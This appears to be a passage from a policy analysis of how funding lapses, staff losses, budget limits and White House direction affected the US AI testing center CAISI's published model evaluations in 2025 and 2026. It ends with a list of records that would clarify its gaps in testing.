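| 1 May 2026 | Full-year act | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
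| 5 May 2026 | Full-year act | Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| June 2026 | Full-year act | Officials reportedly tell the center to stop publishing model assessments |
| 17 July 2026 | Full-year act | Assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 20 July 2026 | Full-year act | News of Fall's resignation |
| 23 July 2026 | Full-year act | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK institute |
| Autumn 2026 | CR from 1 October | Officials at the center reportedly receive a request to report informally to a White House office |

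All four published evaluations are of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* appeared a month after the shutdown ended. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) came next. It placed the model about eight months behind the best American ones, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The other two are NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

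CAISI published four reports in fiscal 2026, as many as NIST expects it to publish in fiscal 2027 if its budget doesn't grow. It therefore produced a normal year's output despite the longest full shutdown on record.

It published one evaluation during the 72 days of the CR that followed the shutdown and three during the 250 days under the full-year act, or one every 83 days, so the CR made no visible difference. At the combined rate of one every 80 days, a 43-day lapse would contain about half a report on average, so a lapse with no reports is unsurprising. Four reports are too few for any finer comparison.

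The longest gap between these reports lasted 140 days, from December to May, and NIST had its full-year appropriation for 98 of them. The center did other work in that period. By late March it had published guidance on statistical methods for evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after release, and received about 400 responses to its questions about the security of AI agents, according to a NIST briefing.

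### The models released during the shutdown

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks models on an index of general capability. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead on that index changed hands about every seven weeks (the median). The 2025 shutdown lasted nearly that long. If every lead lasted exactly 49 days, a closure of 43 days would include a change of leader 88 percent of the time. If changes came at random with the same median interval, the chance would be lower:

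1 − 2^(−43/49) ≈ 46 percent

At least three notable models came out during the funding lapse. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, on 15 October. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, the last day of the lapse.

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November, according to NIST, so it either began the work under the shutdown exception or did all of it in the two and a half weeks after reopening. It published the results 36 days after the model's release, compared with 31 days for GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, when NIST had full-year funding. The shutdown may not explain even that five-day difference, because the Kimi report includes download figures for the model's first month and could hardly have appeared before 6 December.

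There is no known CAISI evaluation of the other two. The Kimi report compares the Chinese model with GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss, all of which predate the lapse. This is only weak evidence that CAISI had not tested the newer American models, since it could have shared its results with Anthropic and OpenAI privately.

The shutdown probably mattered more for tests of unreleased models. Anyone can download Kimi K2 Thinking, so CAISI lost little by starting late. GPT-5.1 came out on the last day of the shutdown, and CAISI could have tested it before release only if the exception for "certain activities" covered the work. The shutdown could also have affected tests of models released soon after it ended. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, so a test in the 30 days before release would have overlapped with the shutdown for 19 days.

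Thirty days is now a realistic test period. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to submit advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. In another 43-day shutdown, the entire test period for a model submitted in the first two weeks could pass while NIST was closed. The UK institute would still be open, but it might lack the classified American knowledge that some tests need.

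Interrupted funding is therefore a plausible reason for any pre-release tests CAISI missed in October and November 2025, but nobody outside the government and the companies can say whether it missed any.

### The halt in publishing

The clearest interruption in CAISI's public work came while NIST had full-year funding. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the center to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The report relied on unnamed sources, who said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those officials and that CAISI was still testing models internally.

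By then the full-year act had been law for more than four months, and the next deadline was almost four months away. The executive branch's ongoing review of NIST's spending plan might have delayed new contracts, but posting a finished report costs almost nothing.

The halt was either partial or temporary. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it nine days later. The Kimi K3 assessment followed within a week, and the center updated it on 12 August. According to the Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad, since the center has issued guidance under its new name, but it had apparently published no other model assessment in the 108 days since the Kimi K3 assessment. At the center's earlier pace, a gap that long would occur by chance about one time in four, so it would be weak evidence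 of a halt without the reported instruction.

Figures on how often a model agrees with Chinese Communist Party talking points do seem to have disappeared. The Kimi K2 Thinking report found about 26 percent agreement in Chinese and 7 percent in English, but NIST's summaries of the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments contain no such figures. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that "these results are no longer being published" (Khanna (2026)). His complaint was narrower than the Associated Press's description of it. It concerned propaganda and censorship in Chinese models and the center's lack of a permanent head (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026)).

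Cost is an unlikely reason for dropping these results, because CAISI already had the questions and the method. The administration's AI Action Plan had also called for such research, with publication "as appropriate". For Kimi K3 there may be a technical reason, since the way the model was hosted limited the two institutes to a selection of cyber tests.

In another, much older gap, CAISI has not published an evaluation devoted to an American frontier model since its report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. NIST has since gone through short CRs, a full-year CR, a funding lapse and a regular appropriation, and such reports did not resume under any of them.

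### A budget too small at any time of year

CAISI might test too little even if Congress funded it on time every year. The Associated Press put its $10 million allocation at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. If both comparisons start from $10 million, they imply UK budgets of about $80 million and just under $60 million. The difference may come from exchange rates or from what each count includes. Even on Transformer's figures, the UK institute has nearly twice as much money per employee, which would help it pay for computing and outside experts.

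A new model takes the lead every seven weeks, or seven or eight times a year. The four reports that NIST expects from the current budget would cover roughly half of these models, even if each report covered a different one. This comparison is crude because it leaves out confidential tests and ignores that some models need far more work than others.

Transformer also reported that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may have had too few staff or too little computing power to find any, but its findings may also be confidential, so their absence doesn't establish that it found nothing.

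Officials and legislators of both parties have said CAISI needs more money. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and he wanted an organization that could recruit them for limited "tours of duty".

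Obernolte, whose bill would authorize $20 million a year, told Kratsios that the center would eventually need closer to $100 million. That is almost twice what NIST budgeted for all its AI work in 2026. He had offered an amendment for that amount when the committee considered his bill, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it.

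In June, OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI with more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the center was capable of sophisticated testing. CAISI tests OpenAI's models, so the company has its own reasons to prefer a civilian center it already knows over a security agency, but its praise is still informative because it has seen the center's work. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations had also asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST's AI work and CAISI above the 2026 level (ARI (2026)).

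These requests are for a larger budget, which finishing the appropriations bills on time would not provide by itself. Low funding is a good explanation for how few models CAISI can test but a poor one for sudden changes, because the center's allocation was $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. The unspent money in NIST's AI program also leaves some doubt about how quickly the center could use a larger budget, although that money may have belonged to other AI work.

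### Staff losses

Kevin Stine, who runs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, said in early 2026 that the agency had lost more than 700 positions since January 2025. About 420 people had left by May 2025. Stine's laboratory had lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026).

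The laboratory's encryption validation program is a useful comparison for AI testing. It checks whether commercial products meet federal standards, which requires people who can read hundreds of pages of technical documents. The last 30 validations took an average of 348 days, but the program had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. David Hawes, the program's manager, said this came "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would be much shorter if those people had stayed.

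Staff losses at CAISI could plausibly also slow the work without stopping it, although AI developers don't have to wait in a queue.

There is no public count of how many people left CAISI, and the timing of their departures is unclear. Axios reported job losses at the center in 2025, and the Associated Press reported departures in 2026. Stine's figures don't include CAISI, which is separate from his laboratory. He said that critical technologies and the administration's priorities would get adequate resources. CAISI still had highly regarded specialists in July 2026. Transformer names CAISI's head of AI safety as Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning its models with human intentions.

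The best evidence that staff losses explain the gaps is the period of more than nine months without a major model evaluation, which ended just before the shutdown. NIST lost hundreds of people in those months, but the administration also changed the center's name and priorities, so the timing fits either cause. Staff losses explain the events of 2026 less well. The center published three evaluations between May and July, after most of NIST's reported losses, and a shortage of evaluators would not require officials to order a halt in publishing.

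### Direction from the White House

The administration has not held a consistent view of CAISI's purpose. In July 2025 Kratsios said that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety. FedScoop's *Kratsios* reports that he wanted NIST to return to standards and measurement so that industry could run its own evaluations. In January 2026 he told a House hearing that CAISI should focus on standards, though he supported making it permanent, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Six months later he described model testing as important work that needed more money.

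In April, between those two hearings, the White House forced out the center's director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, asking him to resign four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall took over and left after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to a Department of Commerce official, Fall's appointment was interim from the outset. If so, the center has had a permanent head for only four days since April. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI as well.

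These changes didn't stop the center's work. CAISI published the GLM-5.2 assessment three days before news of Fall's resignation and the Kimi K3 assessment three days after it. A director who stayed longer might have defended the center better in disputes with other parts of the government, but that is hard to test.

Officials also reduced the center's visibility and influence. According to the Wall Street Journal, the White House told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements, and a national security memo published in June omitted the center from its section on AI threats. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Gold Eagle, a White House initiative on AI and cybersecurity, named the Department of Commerce as a participant but not CAISI. These actions do not mean the agreements with the three developers ended.

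In June, the Department of Commerce blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for nearly three weeks. This is the clearest case in which a test took place but had little influence. CAISI seems to have tested the model involved days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision, which Transformer attributes to a contest among the President's advisers. More money or an earlier appropriation would not have changed who made that decision.

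Two former government officials told the Associated Press that in autumn 2026 the center's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

There are some good reasons not to treat the White House as simply hostile to testing. The administration asked to make CAISI's budget about two and a half times as large and approved three new agreements with developers. Security officials may have a legitimate reason to withhold some results, since a detailed account of how a model finds and exploits software flaws could help attackers. Much of the evidence for White House pressure comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have lost an internal dispute.

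Even so, an instruction from higher officials explains the publishing halt better than the other causes do, because reporters describe one being given. The officials who gave it also had an interest in the outcome. The Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, while others in the administration thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

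The instruction was supposed to apply while the administration implemented the order. Axios reported that by early August the White House had met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework but had not announced its contents or when companies would start using it. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 6 October. It is therefore unclear whether the reason for the halt still applies, or how much of the testing CAISI will do in future.

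### What unpublished tests hide

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but had published only about five reports on particular models or groups of models. Because most of its testing isn't reported publicly, its list of publications might look the same whether it stopped testing during the six-week shutdown that began in October 2025 or worked throughout.

The Kimi K3 assessment shows some of this hidden work. CAISI and the UK institute disabled the safeguards on leading American models to measure their full capabilities, then compared them with Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, the American models reached the most serious level of attack about 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. NIST doesn't name the American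 models in its account of these two results, so readers can't tell which model did what or whether the tests took place before release.

CAISI's agreements let it give developers test results privately so that they can improve their safeguards, and companies might share less if every weakness became public. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer fixed the weaknesses CAISI found, or whether CAISI had enough time to find them. They also can't tell whether a test never happened or officials kept its results secret, and those problems call for different remedies.

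A few administrative records would help to separate the explanations.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates of each evaluation, with the model's release date | Whether the 2025 lapse stopped or delayed tests, and whether any finished too late |
| Time sheets for October and November 2025 | How many evaluators worked during the lapse, and on what |
| CAISI's monthly obligations, separate from other AI work | Whether tests waited for money or money sat unused |
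| Tests the center declined or shortened, with the reason | Whether it lacked staff, computing or access to the model |
| Monthly staff numbers and reasons for leaving | Whether testing slowed after people left |
| Finished reports awaiting approval, and who withheld them | Whether officials stopped publication, and for how long |

NIST could release most of these dates and totals without describing any model's weaknesses. It could identify unreleased models by number until their developers announced them. The record of declined and shortened tests would be especially useful, because a list of completed evaluations doesn't show whether other tests were missed because the center was short of money or because developers did not approach it in time.
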